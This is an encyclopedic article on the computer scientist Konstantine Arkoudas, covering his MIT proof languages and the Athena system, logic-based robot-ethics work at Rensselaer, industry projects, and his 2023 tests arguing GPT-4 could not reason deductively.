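# Konstantine Arkoudas: from MIT proof languages to testing how language models reason

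## Who is Konstantine Arkoudas, and what did he build at MIT?

Konstantine Arkoudas is a computer scientist who designs languages for writing proofs that a machine can check. AI researchers read him mainly for his 2023 argument that OpenAI's GPT-4 could not reason, and for his later tests, in which newer models have to write proofs in a small language that goes back to his MIT years. GPT-4 and its successors are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and usually trained further to follow instructions.

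The argument and the tests both depend on deduction, which is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The premises are then said to entail the conclusion. Entailment can hold without anybody having noticed, but a formal proof has to be written by a person or a program. It is a series of steps in an exact notation, each following a stated rule. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step follows the rules.

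Ideally, a set of rules proves exactly what the premises entail, but whether it does depends on the rules, according to logic notes from Harvey Mudd College. Logicians call rules sound if they never prove anything the premises do not entail. Much of what Arkoudas built at MIT was meant to guarantee soundness while keeping proofs readable.

### Education and thesis

Arkoudas's old MIT home page, *Konstantine Arkoudas*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science with a minor in philosophy from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (1993), master's degrees in computer science and philosophy, and a doctorate in computer science from MIT (2000). He then worked briefly for a start-up in Manhattan and returned to MIT for two years as a postdoc, first in the AI Lab's Dynamic Languages Group and then in the Program Analysis Group.

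Arkoudas's 421-page doctoral thesis, *Denotational proof languages* (2000), treats a proof as a kind of program, so that running the proof is the same as checking it. This idea reflects the background of Olin Shivers, a specialist in programming languages and the only advisor named in MIT's record of the thesis.

### What it means to run a proof

The starting point is natural deduction, a style of formal proof close to ordinary mathematical argument. Gentzen and Jaśkowski each described it in 1934. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*, its distinguishing feature is the subproof, a stretch of argument that rests on a temporary premise. A mathematician who writes "suppose n is even" and argues from there is writing a subproof. Subproofs are awkward for a machine to check because it must track, at each line, which suppositions are still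 in force and which results it may use.

A denotational proof language (DPL) handles this with an assumption base, the set of sentences taken as given or already proved at that point in the proof. The word "denotational" comes from the theory of programming languages, where a program's meaning can be given as a function from the computer's memory before the run to its memory afterwards. In the tutorial *Natural Deduction Language*, Arkoudas (2004) similarly treats the meaning of a proof as a function that takes an assumption base and returns either the sentence the proof establishes or an error.

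Three rules show most of the machinery. Write β for the assumption base, F and G for sentences, and D for a proof.

- **Modus ponens.** Applied to F⇒G ("if F then G") and F, it yields G, provided that both sentences are in β. Otherwise it yields an error.
- **Composition, D₁; D₂.** The checker evaluates D₁ in β. If the result is F, it evaluates D₂ in β with F added. This is how an earlier result becomes available to later steps.
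- **Assume F, then D.** The checker evaluates D in β with F added. If the result is G, the whole block yields F⇒G. The supposition F then leaves the assumption base, and logicians say that the block has discharged it.

In a DPL, the evaluation rules pass the assumption base along in the background, so the person writing the proof never has to spell it out. In sequent systems, an older alternative, every line carries its own list of premises, which the user has to manage.

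The soundness theorem for such a language states that if evaluating D in β yields F, then β entails F. Arkoudas (2001) explains in *Certified Computation* that this holds because anything a proof in the language produces, however elaborate the proof, could also be derived from β by the primitive rules alone. The guarantee therefore depends on the primitive rules being sound. It doesn't ensure that the sentences in the assumption base β are true, and if one is false, some of the conclusions derived from it may be false too.

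### One proof, line by line

The premises A⇒B, not-A⇒C and C⇒D entail "B or D", which is easy to see without a formal proof. If "B or D" is false, then B and D are both false. A must then be false for the first premise to hold, and C must be false for the third to hold. But if A and C are both false, the second premise is false. So no assignment of true and false makes all the premises true and the conclusion false.

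A checker needs a proof in its own rules, so this observation is not enough. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (2025), Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou, of the company Seer, give such a proof in NDL, the small natural-deduction language they use to test models. The proof proceeds by cases on A. The table follows it and shows how each line changes the assumption base, which starts with the three premises.

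| Step | Line of the proof | Effect on the assumption base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or not-A, by the law of excluded middle | Adds "A or not-A" |
| 2 | Assume A | Adds A, inside this block only |
| 3 | B, by modus ponens on A⇒B and A | Adds B, inside this block only |
| 4 | B or D, from B | Block ends: A and B leave, and A⇒(B or D) enters |
| 5 | Assume not-A | Adds not-A, inside this block only |
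| 6 | C, by modus ponens on not-A⇒C and not-A | Adds C, inside this block only |
| 7 | D, by modus ponens on C⇒D and C | Adds D, inside this block only |
| 8 | B or D, from D | Block ends: not-A, C and D leave, and not-A⇒(B or D) enters |
| 9 | B or D, by cases | Result of the whole proof |

The rule at step 9 needs a disjunction and two conditionals, one for each side of the disjunction, with the same consequence. All three are in the base by then, from steps 1, 4 and 8, so the rule yields "B or D". The proof reaches this conclusion without establishing whether A is true.

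If the writer forgets step 6, the checker finds C⇒D in the assumption base at step 7 but not C, so modus ponens yields an error at the line where the argument fails. The conclusion still follows from the premises, but this text doesn't prove it.

Another mistake is easier for a human reader to miss. In the second case, the writer might skip C and D and write "B or D, from B", because B was proved a few lines earlier. But B depended on the supposition A and left the assumption base when the first block closed, so the checker stops at this step as well. A line also fails if its stated conclusion is wrong. If the writer announces C at step 3, modus ponens still yields B, which doesn't match.

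NDL has changed but kept its name. Arkoudas (2001) introduced it in *Type-alpha DPLs* for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" used in the example. The 2004 tutorial describes a larger version with quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") and equality. The version for testing models is propositional again and is a subset of Athena, the full system Arkoudas wrote.

### Checking a proof and searching for one

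Nothing so far helps anybody find a proof. Arkoudas kept the two jobs apart by defining two classes of language. In a type-alpha DPL, such as NDL, one can write a proof out and check it, and that is all. Evaluation always terminates, in time proportional to the length of the proof by the 2001 account. (For the larger 2004 version of NDL, Arkoudas gives a worst case that grows with the square of the length.)

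A type-omega DPL adds programmable search through what Arkoudas (2001), in *Type-omega DPLs*, calls a method. A method is a "proof recipe" that takes arguments and carries out a deduction suited to them. Methods can branch, loop and call other methods, so a badly written one may run forever. But a method cannot return a sentence that does not follow from the assumption base, because each deductive step goes through the same evaluation rules as a proof written by hand.

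*Certified Computation* illustrates the division with a toy example: determining whether a natural number is even or odd. It starts from three axioms: zero is even, the successor of an even number is odd, and the successor of an odd number is even. An ordinary program would count down to zero, then flip between "even" and "odd" on the way back up. Arkoudas's method also counts down, but on the way back up it proves whether each number is even or odd. For 2, it produces the theorem that 2 is even, and Athena can print the five-step primitive proof behind it: zero is even; if zero is even then 1 is odd; so 1 is odd; if 1 is odd then 2 is even; so 2 is even.

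Arkoudas calls this printed proof a certificate. Checking it takes less work than finding it, because the checker skips the countdown, which is about half of what the method does. A reader who has the certificate doesn't need to trust the method, only the three axioms, a couple of inference rules and a very simple checker.

Arkoudas argues that a program for testing answers can be as hard to get right as the program it tests, and that sometimes no such tester can exist. For example, compilers routinely translate programs into machine code, but no procedure can decide in general whether a given piece of machine code behaves the same as a given source program. The traditional alternative is to prove the program correct once and for all. He grants that this is better in principle, but thinks it is usually feasible only for small and relatively simple algorithms. Certifying each answer as it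 comes is easier, but the extra work recurs on every run. In his experience, that work stayed proportional to the original computation, though he says he had not studied the question formally.

Certification guarantees only soundness. A method that never returns anything is sound, as Arkoudas notes, but it is also useless. He still thought soundness was worth having because most programs do return something, and the usual problem is knowing whether to believe the result.

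A correct proof can contain unnecessary detours. Arkoudas (2005), in *Simplifying Proofs in Fitch-Style Natural Deduction Systems*, gave a procedure that removes them from natural-deduction proofs and never makes a proof longer. His formal semantics was useful here because it gives each proof an exact meaning, so one can show that an edited version still means the same thing.

### Athena and the file system

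Arkoudas designed and implemented Athena during his doctorate. It is a type-omega DPL for first-order logic, in which statements can cover all objects of a given sort (all numbers, all files) but not all properties of those objects. Athena includes a general programming language in the style of Scheme. It also connects to the automated theorem provers Vampire and SPASS, which search for proofs, and to Paradox, which looks for small finite models of a set of sentences. Alexandru Salcianu was using Athena in 2004 to prove program analyses correct, and the project page credits him with packaging the system and persuading Arkoudas to release it as free software.

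The most substantial early test was a file system. In *Verifying a file system implementation*, Arkoudas, Zee and colleagues set out to prove that a basic Unix-like design stores and returns data correctly. They wrote an abstract description, in which a file system is just a map from file names to sequences of bytes, and a concrete one with fixed-size disk blocks and the records (inodes) that track which blocks belong to which file. They aimed to show that reading and writing through the concrete version always agrees with the abstract one, in any state reachable by a finite series of writes.

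Most of the difficulty lies in writing. Suppose a program writes a byte at position i of one file and then reads position j of the same file or another. The proof that both descriptions give the same answer splits into eight cases, depending on whether the file and position are the same, whether the file existed before, and where i and j fall relative to its old length. The team first had to show that the data structures stay consistent. This meant proving that each of the 10 operations that change the state preserves each of 12 invariants, which took 120 lemmas.

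The finished proof has 283 lemmas and theorems in roughly 5,000 lines of Athena. It took a month and a half of one person's full-time work, and checking it took about nine minutes on a fast Pentium. Athena called Vampire and SPASS more than 2,000 times to fill in tedious steps. This reduced the manual work, but a reader also has to trust those two large programs unless something rechecks their output.

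Arkoudas and his colleagues concluded that full correctness proofs for core system components "may very well be within reach", contrary to the standard wisdom of the time. Their result supports this for algorithms and data structures, but less well for working software, because the team wrote the implementation as pseudocode and translated it into logical axioms by hand. The proof depends on its assumption base being right, so it would not rule out a mistake in that translation or a difference between the pseudocode and the code that somebody actually runs.

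### The textbook with David Musser

Arkoudas later turned Athena into a teaching tool with David R. Musser, a computer scientist at Rensselaer. Musser is best known for his work with Alexander Stepanov on generic programming, which means writing algorithms that work across many types of data. That work led to the C++ Standard Template Library. Arkoudas and Musser's 941-page book, *Fundamental proof methods in computer science* (2017), teaches students to read and write proofs by having them write Athena code.

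According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, the book has more than 300 exercises, most with full solutions. It teaches standard proof methods: equational reasoning (replacing equals by equals), several forms of induction, case analysis and contradiction. Unlike in an ordinary course, a computer checks each proof the student attempts. A student who reuses a result from a closed subproof, as in the faulty version of the example above, gets an error at that line without waiting for someone to grade the work. The book also covers proofs that a system or algorithm has the properties its designers want, which is the subject Arkoudas had started with.

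### Athena beside better-known systems

HOL and Isabelle, two established proof assistants, offer a similar guarantee of soundness in a different way. Both descend from LCF, a system in which theorems have their own data type, and the type system ensures that only a small core of trusted code can create them. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof is itself a typed expression, and checking the proof means checking its type. Athena needs no type system for soundness. Its syntax separates deductions from ordinary computations, and Athena checks the deductions against the assumption base as the proof runs.

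Arkoudas and his colleagues claimed that Athena's practical advantage was in writing search procedures, which HOL and Isabelle call tactics. They wrote that every other tactic language they knew worked on sequents, whereas Athena users write these procedures, called methods, in the same natural-deduction style as proofs. The advantage was smaller for the proofs themselves, because Isabelle already had Isar, a language for structured, readable proofs. Athena's first-order logic suits provers like Vampire but is less expressive than the higher-order logics of HOL and Isabelle.

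Athena is used far less than Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. Isabelle was used to prove the seL4 operating-system kernel correct, Rocq was used to do the same for the CompCert C compiler, and Lean has a mathematical library with hundreds of contributors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou list versions of MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal mathematics problems, in Lean, Metamath, Isabelle and HOL Light, but not in Athena. Nobody seems to have published a count of Athena's users, but much of the early work came from people at MIT. Hao (2002), in *Using a denotational proof language to verify dataflow analyses*, applied a DPL to the analyses that compilers run on programs, and Arvizo (2002), in *A Virtual Machine for a Type-omega Denotational Proof Language*, built a compiler and virtual machine for a variant of Athena. Arkoudas took Athena to Rensselaer, where he used it for machine ethics.

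## What did he do at Rensselaer with Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, and then in industry?

After MIT, Arkoudas joined the research faculty of Rensselaer's cognitive science department. He writes on his undated MIT page only that he held the post "until last year", so the dates must be inferred from his papers. The firmest evidence is a May 2006 preprint listing Rensselaer as his affiliation. His papers with Selmer Bringsjord, a colleague there, began with a 2004 conference paper and continued until at least 2009, and he probably held the post for much of that time.

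Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong* describes Bringsjord as head of the cognitive science department. He works in logicist AI, which represents knowledge in formal logic and treats thinking as inference over that knowledge. Paul Bello, who wrote about robot ethics with Arkoudas and Bringsjord, belonged to the same laboratory, the Rensselaer AI & Reasoning Lab. A grant from the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, partly funded the work.

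### A proof before every action

In his widely read 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of powerful machines that people could not control. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, replied that engineers could prevent such a future. They proposed that robots should "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic that humans have selected. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

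Human overseers first choose an ethical code, and specialists translate it into formulas. They add general truths (if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, then the first is later than the third) and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital. Before each meaningful action, the robot needs a proof from all these formulas that the action is permissible. If the automatic search cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends what it is doing and humans take over, with the help of an interactive system such as Athena.

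The second condition requires robots to perform every action obligatory for them, apart from ties and conflicts. Without it, a robot that never did anything would pass, much as an Athena method that never returns anything is sound.

Bringsjord and colleagues gave three reasons for using logic. Ethicists already state their theories as sentences and argue over them, and logic had a long record of success in computer science. The third reason was trust, since a robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case, whereas a proof covers all the cases its premises describe. This advantage carries over to a physical robot only if the formulas describe the ward correctly and the robot follows the proof's conclusion.

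They also wanted people to be able to read the proofs, so they asked for natural deduction. Many automated provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that non-specialists can barely read. One of their examples is a short proof in NDL, which Rensselaer was using to teach logic. It shows that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p, a theorem that the early AI program Logic Theorist had proved in 1956 to great fanfare.

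### The logic and its encoding

Standard deontic logic adds to ordinary logic an operator that can be written Ought(P), meaning "it ought to be the case that P". Under one axiom, Ought(P→Q) and Ought(P) together imply Ought(Q). Another rules out conflicting duties, so if Ought(P) holds, Ought(not-P) does not.

This logic has no agents. It can express that a patient ought to receive a drug, but not who ought to give it. The three turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "agent α sees to it that P" and another for "α ought to see to it that P". Yuko Murakami had recently given Horty's logic a set of axioms and shown that a procedure can decide whether any given formula is a theorem.

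The team had already encoded a natural-deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, which AAAI (2005), the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, lists among 19 papers from a symposium on machine ethics. The encoding has to get round a limitation of Athena's first-order logic, which has no operator like "ought" that applies to whole sentences. The 2006 paper describes a simple version of the trick, which is to treat the sentences of the deontic logic as objects. "Not" becomes a function n, "ought to see to it that" becomes a function o, and a predicate T marks a sentence as a theorem. The rule that robot R1 ought not to perform an action called term, if a code called O* is in force, then reads:

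O* ⇒ T(o(r1, n(term)))

This is an ordinary first-order formula, so provers such as Vampire can work with it. Athena guarantees that each step follows the encoded rules, but a person has to make sure that those rules match Horty's.

### Two robots in a hospital

The worked example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. R1 could switch off H1's life support without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay H2's medication to save the hospital money.

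Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes. It is best if both patients get their care, bad if only the medication is late, worse if only the life support stops, and worst if both happen. They then compare four codes: J, a harsh utilitarian code; O, which is closer to common sense; and J* and O*, which extend those two to cover both robots.

| Code | What it requires | Possible outcomes if the robots comply | Does the code prove the best outcome? |
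|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | Worse or worst, depending on R2 | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | Best or worse, depending on R1 | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | Worst | No |
| O* | R2 does not delay the drug and R1 does not end life support | Best | Yes |

The human overseer gets the answers in the last column by assuming each code in turn and asking the system whether the best outcome follows. Under O*, R1 ought to keep the life support on and R2 ought to deliver the drug, and if both do, the best outcome follows.

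A "no" instead requires a situation in which all the premises hold but the conclusion fails. Such a situation is easy to find for O, which has no rule about R1. R2 could deliver the drug while R1 switches off the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome can be obtained only under O*. That is a little too strong, because the robots might still behave well under O, though nothing guarantees it.

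The paper assumes that a robot does what it ought to do whenever the obligation is "stringent", meaning that the robot is obliged to make sure it has that obligation. The codes in the table state only plain obligations, so somebody still has to show that these are stringent. The paper leaves that to human oversight and the interactive system.

In the preprint, the formula for J* requires R2 to delay the medication, but the English sentence beneath it assigns the job to R1. The mistake is harmless here because the rest of the example makes the intention clear. But a proof checker cannot detect this kind of mismatch between a code in English and a code in logic, because it receives only the formulas.

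### Objections and replies

Bringsjord and colleagues expressed no preference among ethical theories. They wanted to provide technology for whatever code the overseers select, even a mixture, such as utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. The question of who chooses the code also comes up in an article in Scientific American. According to the article, machines usually work in limited domains, where most ethicists would agree about most situations, and where they disagree, machines should not be allowed to decide.

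That is a fair answer to honest disagreement, but it does not help against an overseer who picks J*, because the method would enforce J* as faithfully as O*.

Whether R1 may switch off a machine depends on whether a human has authorized it. A proof takes that fact as a premise, so it doesn't establish that the robot has perceived the fact correctly. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes a more general objection, that a robot needs to judge its situation and what the people around it believe, as well as follow ethical rules. The 2006 paper hardly addresses this and mentions perception only once, as an example of logic running in real time.

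A later reply from Bringsjord's group, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), considered several artificial agents that report what they sense to an "adjudicator", which has to resolve an ethical problem even when the reports contradict each other. This helps when one sensor is wrong and another is right, but if all of them make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to notice.

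**Is the inference too slow?** Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that more expressive logics are harder to reason in, and that proofs in the hybrid logics they had in mind would take time. They estimated that a realistic application would need at most four million formulas and pointed to existing systems that reasoned over sets of that size fast enough. They also expected provers to keep improving.

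But they gave no timings for the hospital example, and a first-order prover may search forever when no proof exists. A robot can also do harm by waiting for permission, because a patient in pain gets no drug while the search runs or a human is on the way. According to Rensselaer, Bringsjord's later design puts each decision through a quick check before any slower reasoning. Logicians have also kept working on the family of logics that includes Horty's, and *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics (2024)* gives procedures that always reach an answer ("STIT" stands for "sees to it that").

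**What if someone has already broken a rule?** This was the first difficulty the three raised against themselves, using a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Suppose that:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he will.
3. If Jones doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
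4. Jones doesn't perform it.

This situation is possible and has probably happened, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from it. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to, and an axiom rules out conflicting duties. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a robot that reasoned this way could "prove" that any action was permissible, at the moment when a human had failed and the patient most needed it to behave well. The three wrote that existing logics could handle such cases and that they were working to adapt and mechanize them.

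They also accepted that the approach is useless where nobody can write the ethical code down. They recommended that engineers not deploy robots in life-or-death situations unless the governing principles can be put in plain language. Even Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not harm a human, needed a more expressive logic than the one in the hospital example. Their formula for the law also relies on a predicate, "injurious", that someone would have to define.

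The papers show that Athena can check proofs in a logic of obligation, and that a person can use such proofs to compare ethical codes. The 2006 paper reports no trial on a robot.

### Reasoning about beliefs

Arkoudas and Bringsjord applied similar methods to what people know and believe. Their paper for the 2004 conference dealt with logics of knowledge for several agents, and in 2008 they published a formal treatment of the false-belief task, a test from developmental psychology. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this has to predict where Sally will look when she comes back. Most children under about four point to the box, where the marble is, while older children point to the basket, where Sally thinks it is.

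A logical account has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. Sally saw the marble go into the basket, so she believes it was there. She also believes that things stay where they are unless something moves them, and she did not see anything move the marble, so she still believes, falsely, that it is in the basket. Ordinary first-order logic handles such reasoning badly because "Sally believes that" is an operator on sentences, like "ought", and replacing one true sentence inside it with another can make the whole statement false, since Sally may believe only the first. Bringsjord's group later combined belief, events and obligation in a single system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, and used it for robot ethics.

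A proof of this kind gives the right prediction once somebody has translated the story into formulas, but it does not show whether children reason in a similar way.

Arkoudas and Bringsjord also wrote a 30-page chapter, "Philosophical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence", for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Arkoudas had left Rensselaer by then, but he remained interested in the subject and cited the chapter in *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (2023), a commentary on language models.

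### Telcordia, Bloomberg and Amazon

His first industrial research post after Rensselaer was at Telcordia, a telecommunications laboratory formerly part of Bell Labs. As a senior research scientist, he worked mostly on AI and on formal methods for problems in telephone and computer networks. He then spent seven years at Bloomberg, the financial information company, where he led the question-answering and auto-complete teams, according to his biography at KInIT, a Slovak research institute. At Amazon he ran several language-understanding teams in Alexa AI, the group behind the company's voice assistant, and in Amazon Search. A mentor profile lists Head of Mission-Aware Search as one of his titles there.

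While working on Alexa, Arkoudas helped create a public dataset about ordering pizza. Voice assistants traditionally assign one "intent" to a request and a label to each word. That isn't enough for "two large pizzas with ham and one diet coke", because the system must also match each number to its item. *PIZZA* (Arkoudas, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of representing such orders as trees. TOP puts labels around the customer's own words, and a variant of it drops the words that carry no information. EXR contains none of the customer's language, only a structure that the ordering software can execute.

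The team wrote a grammar of about 50 lines, plus lists of toppings, drinks and so on, and used them to generate roughly 2.5 million orders as training data. The 1,357 test orders came from people. For the neural model, the team used BART, a language model that Facebook researchers had released in 2019. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole order was right.

| System | All test orders | The 434 orders that the grammar got wrong |
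|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 68% | 0% |
| BART trained on TOP | 62% | 28% |
| BART trained on TOP without the extra words | 72% | 41% |
| BART trained on EXR | 79% | 59% |

BART learned only from orders that the grammar had produced, yet with EXR it parsed more than half of the orders that the grammar failed on. These were mostly unusual phrasings, such as "and also add some extra cheese". It also made mistakes that the grammar did not. For example, in a long order for three kinds of pizza and four Pepsis, BART merged two of the pizzas into one and left out two toppings. The figures imply that a system that always chose the better of the two parses would get about 87% of the orders right.

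EXR had an advantage only with the strong pretrained model. An older type of network, trained from scratch, did worse with EXR (33%) than with TOP (41%). The test is also easier than it may seem, because about three quarters of the human-written orders, counting those set aside for development, are paraphrases of orders that the grammar had generated. EXR can represent "three pizzas, one with peppers and the others with ham", which TOP cannot, but the team removed such orders from the free-form part of the data so that they could compare all the notations. Each new menu item also requires retraining the model, which Arkoudas and colleagues thought manageable for a restaurant but much harder for a music service with tens of millions of names.

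### Dyania Health

By August 2023 Arkoudas was at Dyania Health, the affiliation he gave on the title page of *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. Eirini Schlosser founded the company in 2019. According to Endeavor Greece's *Dyania Health*, the company's product, Synapsis AI, uses LLMs to read patients' medical records and identify those who may qualify for a clinical trial.

The KInIT biography mentions a post as chief technology officer of an unnamed start-up that matches medical records to trials. Dyania fits that description and may well be the start-up, but the 2023 paper gives no job title, so his position at Dyania is unconfirmed.

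Cleveland Clinic (2025) compared Synapsis AI with two experienced research nurses at finding patients for a melanoma study. The system took 2.5 minutes on average to find a suitable patient, with 96% accuracy, while nurse review took 427 minutes, with 95% accuracy. The result covers a single study, and it can't be credited to Arkoudas in particular because nobody has published what he contributed to the system.

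## Why did he argue in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reason and that rogue AI was far-fetched?

Arkoudas began writing about chatbots in January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He questioned ChatGPT on subjects including everyday physics, spatial layouts, other people's beliefs, simple logic and mathematics for an informal commentary that *Philosophy & Technology* published later that year. Many critics were calling such systems "stochastic parrots", a term that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had coined in 2021 for models that string words together by their statistics, without reference to meaning.

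Arkoudas thought the term "stochastic parrot" no longer fitted LLMs. He held that they form genuine abstractions and can be creative, and he expected many new applications. But he also thought their reasoning was much more limited than people realized, which is why his paper's title ends with "But it also Claims that 1 is Greater than 1".

That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Arkoudas found it much better in every respect. But in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, which he submitted in July and revised in August, he concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

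### What he tested

Arkoudas limited the question to deduction because it has clear standards. A conclusion either follows from the premises or it doesn't. He used "deduction" broadly to include finding counterexamples, since one can prove that a counterexample works, and computation, since working out a product amounts to deriving an equation.

Arkoudas did not claim that LLMs could never reason. No program can settle every question of entailment in first-order logic, so no LLM will either, but he accepted that this proves little, because many problems that are intractable in the worst case are manageable in practice, and humans can't solve everything either. He thought it implausible that an LLM-based system would reason as well as a well-trained engineer of average intelligence, but he did not think anyone could rule it out without questioning the particular system.

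He wrote most of his 21 problems from scratch and altered the familiar ones so that GPT-4 could not answer from memory. He distrusted the standard benchmarks partly because GPT-4 might have been trained on their questions or close paraphrases of them. OpenAI had checked for such overlaps by searching for three random 50-character snippets of each question, but that search would miss a reworded question.

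He also objected that most benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason. He therefore read GPT-4's explanations himself, pointed out errors and observed how it responded.

By Arkoudas's account, GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems. In one, it had to count the subsets of a list of 11 even numbers that add up to 37. The answer is zero, because even numbers never add up to an odd number. GPT-4 answered four, and when he asked to see them, it listed sets containing numbers that were not on the list. It apologized and repeated the mistake several times.

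Another problem needs the same kind of case split as the NDL proof of "B or D". In a stack of five blocks, the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is there a green block directly on top of a non-green one? If the third block is green, it sits on the non-green fourth. If it isn't, the green second block sits on it. The answer is yes either way. GPT-4 instead tried two colorings, misjudged one of them and answered that there was no way to tell.

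### A request for the impossible

Modus tollens is the rule that if every P is Q, and *a* is not Q, then *a* is not P. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for an interpretation of P, Q and *a* in which every P is Q, *a* is not Q, and *a* is P. No such interpretation exists, because *a* would have to be both Q and not Q.

GPT-4 offered a model anyway. It took P to mean "even", Q to mean "positive" and *a* to be −2. It wrote that even numbers are not always positive, which should have ended the attempt, but then listed all three conditions as satisfied. When Arkoudas asked about the first condition, GPT-4 tried multiples of 4 and then replied that there might be no such model.

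He then asked GPT-4 to prove either that a model exists or that none does, and it produced a "proof" that one exists. It defined P as membership of a set containing only *a*, and Q as membership of that set with *a* removed, so nothing is Q. It described "P implies Q" as vacuously true, which would be correct if nothing were P, but *a* is P by GPT-4's own definition.

The opening request is leading because it presupposes that a model exists, and a chatbot might just answer as if one does. But the later question was neutral, and GPT-4 still got it wrong after coming close to the right answer.

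### Seven cards

The other case is a version of the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Seven cards each have a number on one side and a colored patch on the other. The task is to decide which cards one has to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a multiple of 4 on one side, the other side is yellow. Only a multiple of 4 paired with a color other than yellow would break this rule.

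| Visible face | Could this card break the rule? | Did GPT-4 choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes, if the back is not yellow | Yes |
| Red | Yes, if the back is a multiple of 4 | No |
| Green | Yes, if the back is a multiple of 4 | No |
| Yellow | No | Yes |
| 50 | No | Yes |
| 30 | No | Yes |
| 23 | No | No |

GPT-4 wrote that 50 and 30 needed checking in case their backs were yellow. Arkoudas took this as a sign that it had read "if" as "if and only if". That reading requires turning over all seven cards, including 23, but GPT-4 wrote that the back of 23 didn't matter. Arkoudas found this sort of inconsistency throughout the 21 conversations, and it worried him more than the wrong answers did.

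Arkoudas argued that search engines might correct a model's factual errors, but that a model cannot look up whether a new conclusion follows from new premises.

### Could the model call a calculator?

Defenders of LLMs responded to many of these failures by proposing that the model break a problem into parts and send each part to a suitable program, such as a calculator or a theorem prover. Arkoudas replied that this is circular. Deciding how to divide the problem, which programs to call, in what order, and how to combine the results takes planning, and planning takes reasoning, which is the ability in question.

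Even to call a prover once, the model has to choose one that suits the problem, judge whether one call will be enough, translate the problem correctly into the prover's notation and turn the output back into readable prose. Arkoudas knew this division of labor from Athena, where people devised the proof and provers filled in thousands of tedious steps.

Arkoudas is right that tools don't remove the need for reasoning. But relying on them is circular only if planning how to use them is at least as hard for the model as the original task, and often it isn't. Recognizing that a question calls for multiplication is much easier than multiplying two four-digit numbers. Arkoudas supported his argument with the enormous worst-case difficulty of planning, although earlier in the paper he had accepted that hard problems are often manageable in practice. His argument works better for long problems that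 nobody has yet broken into steps.

### How much can 21 conversations prove?

Arkoudas warned that GPT-4 might answer the same prompt differently if asked again. In his experience the errors "tend to be robust", but he did not report how many times he ran each problem or which version of GPT-4 he used.

Readers on the forum Hacker News soon tried the problems themselves. One user, owenversteeg, reported that GPT-4 passed five: the blocks problem, a question about two commuters, one about entropy, one about left and right, and one about whether a woman who had a pulse at 9 AM and died at 11 PM was alive at noon. It failed the seven-card problem. In the same thread, another user still got the wrong answer to the left-right question, and a third got a wrong product for two four-digit numbers.

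The most informative attempt was by a user who repeated one problem ten times. Arkoudas had asked GPT-4 to count 27 negation signs. The user asked whether the number of signs was odd or even and warned GPT-4 about off-by-one errors. GPT-4 counted 27 signs three times, 26 five times, and 24 and 25 once each. Someone who tried this once could have reported either a success or a failure.

These reruns cast doubt on how robust the errors were, but they don't show that GPT-4 was reliable. They are as informal as the original, and some critics suspected that OpenAI kept changing the model behind ChatGPT, which would make any comparison difficult.

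A commenter on *LLMs can't reason?*, a sympathetic Language Log post about the paper, also objected that Arkoudas had ignored known ways of getting better answers, such as sampling several answers and keeping the most common, or having the model explore a tree of partial solutions. The objection matters for judging what GPT-4 could do at its best, but it matters less to someone who asks a question without knowing the answer, because they can't tell which prompt has worked. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (October 2023), which cites Arkoudas, examined repeated prompting.

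He expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking, and replied that whether it is wrong to pick out failures depends on the claim being tested. A buyer who finds a flat tire doesn't care that the other three are fine. A sorting program must work on every input, so a few clear failures disqualify it. This is a good defense of part of his conclusion, that GPT-4 did not reason well enough to serve as an off-the-shelf component in science, medicine or engineering.

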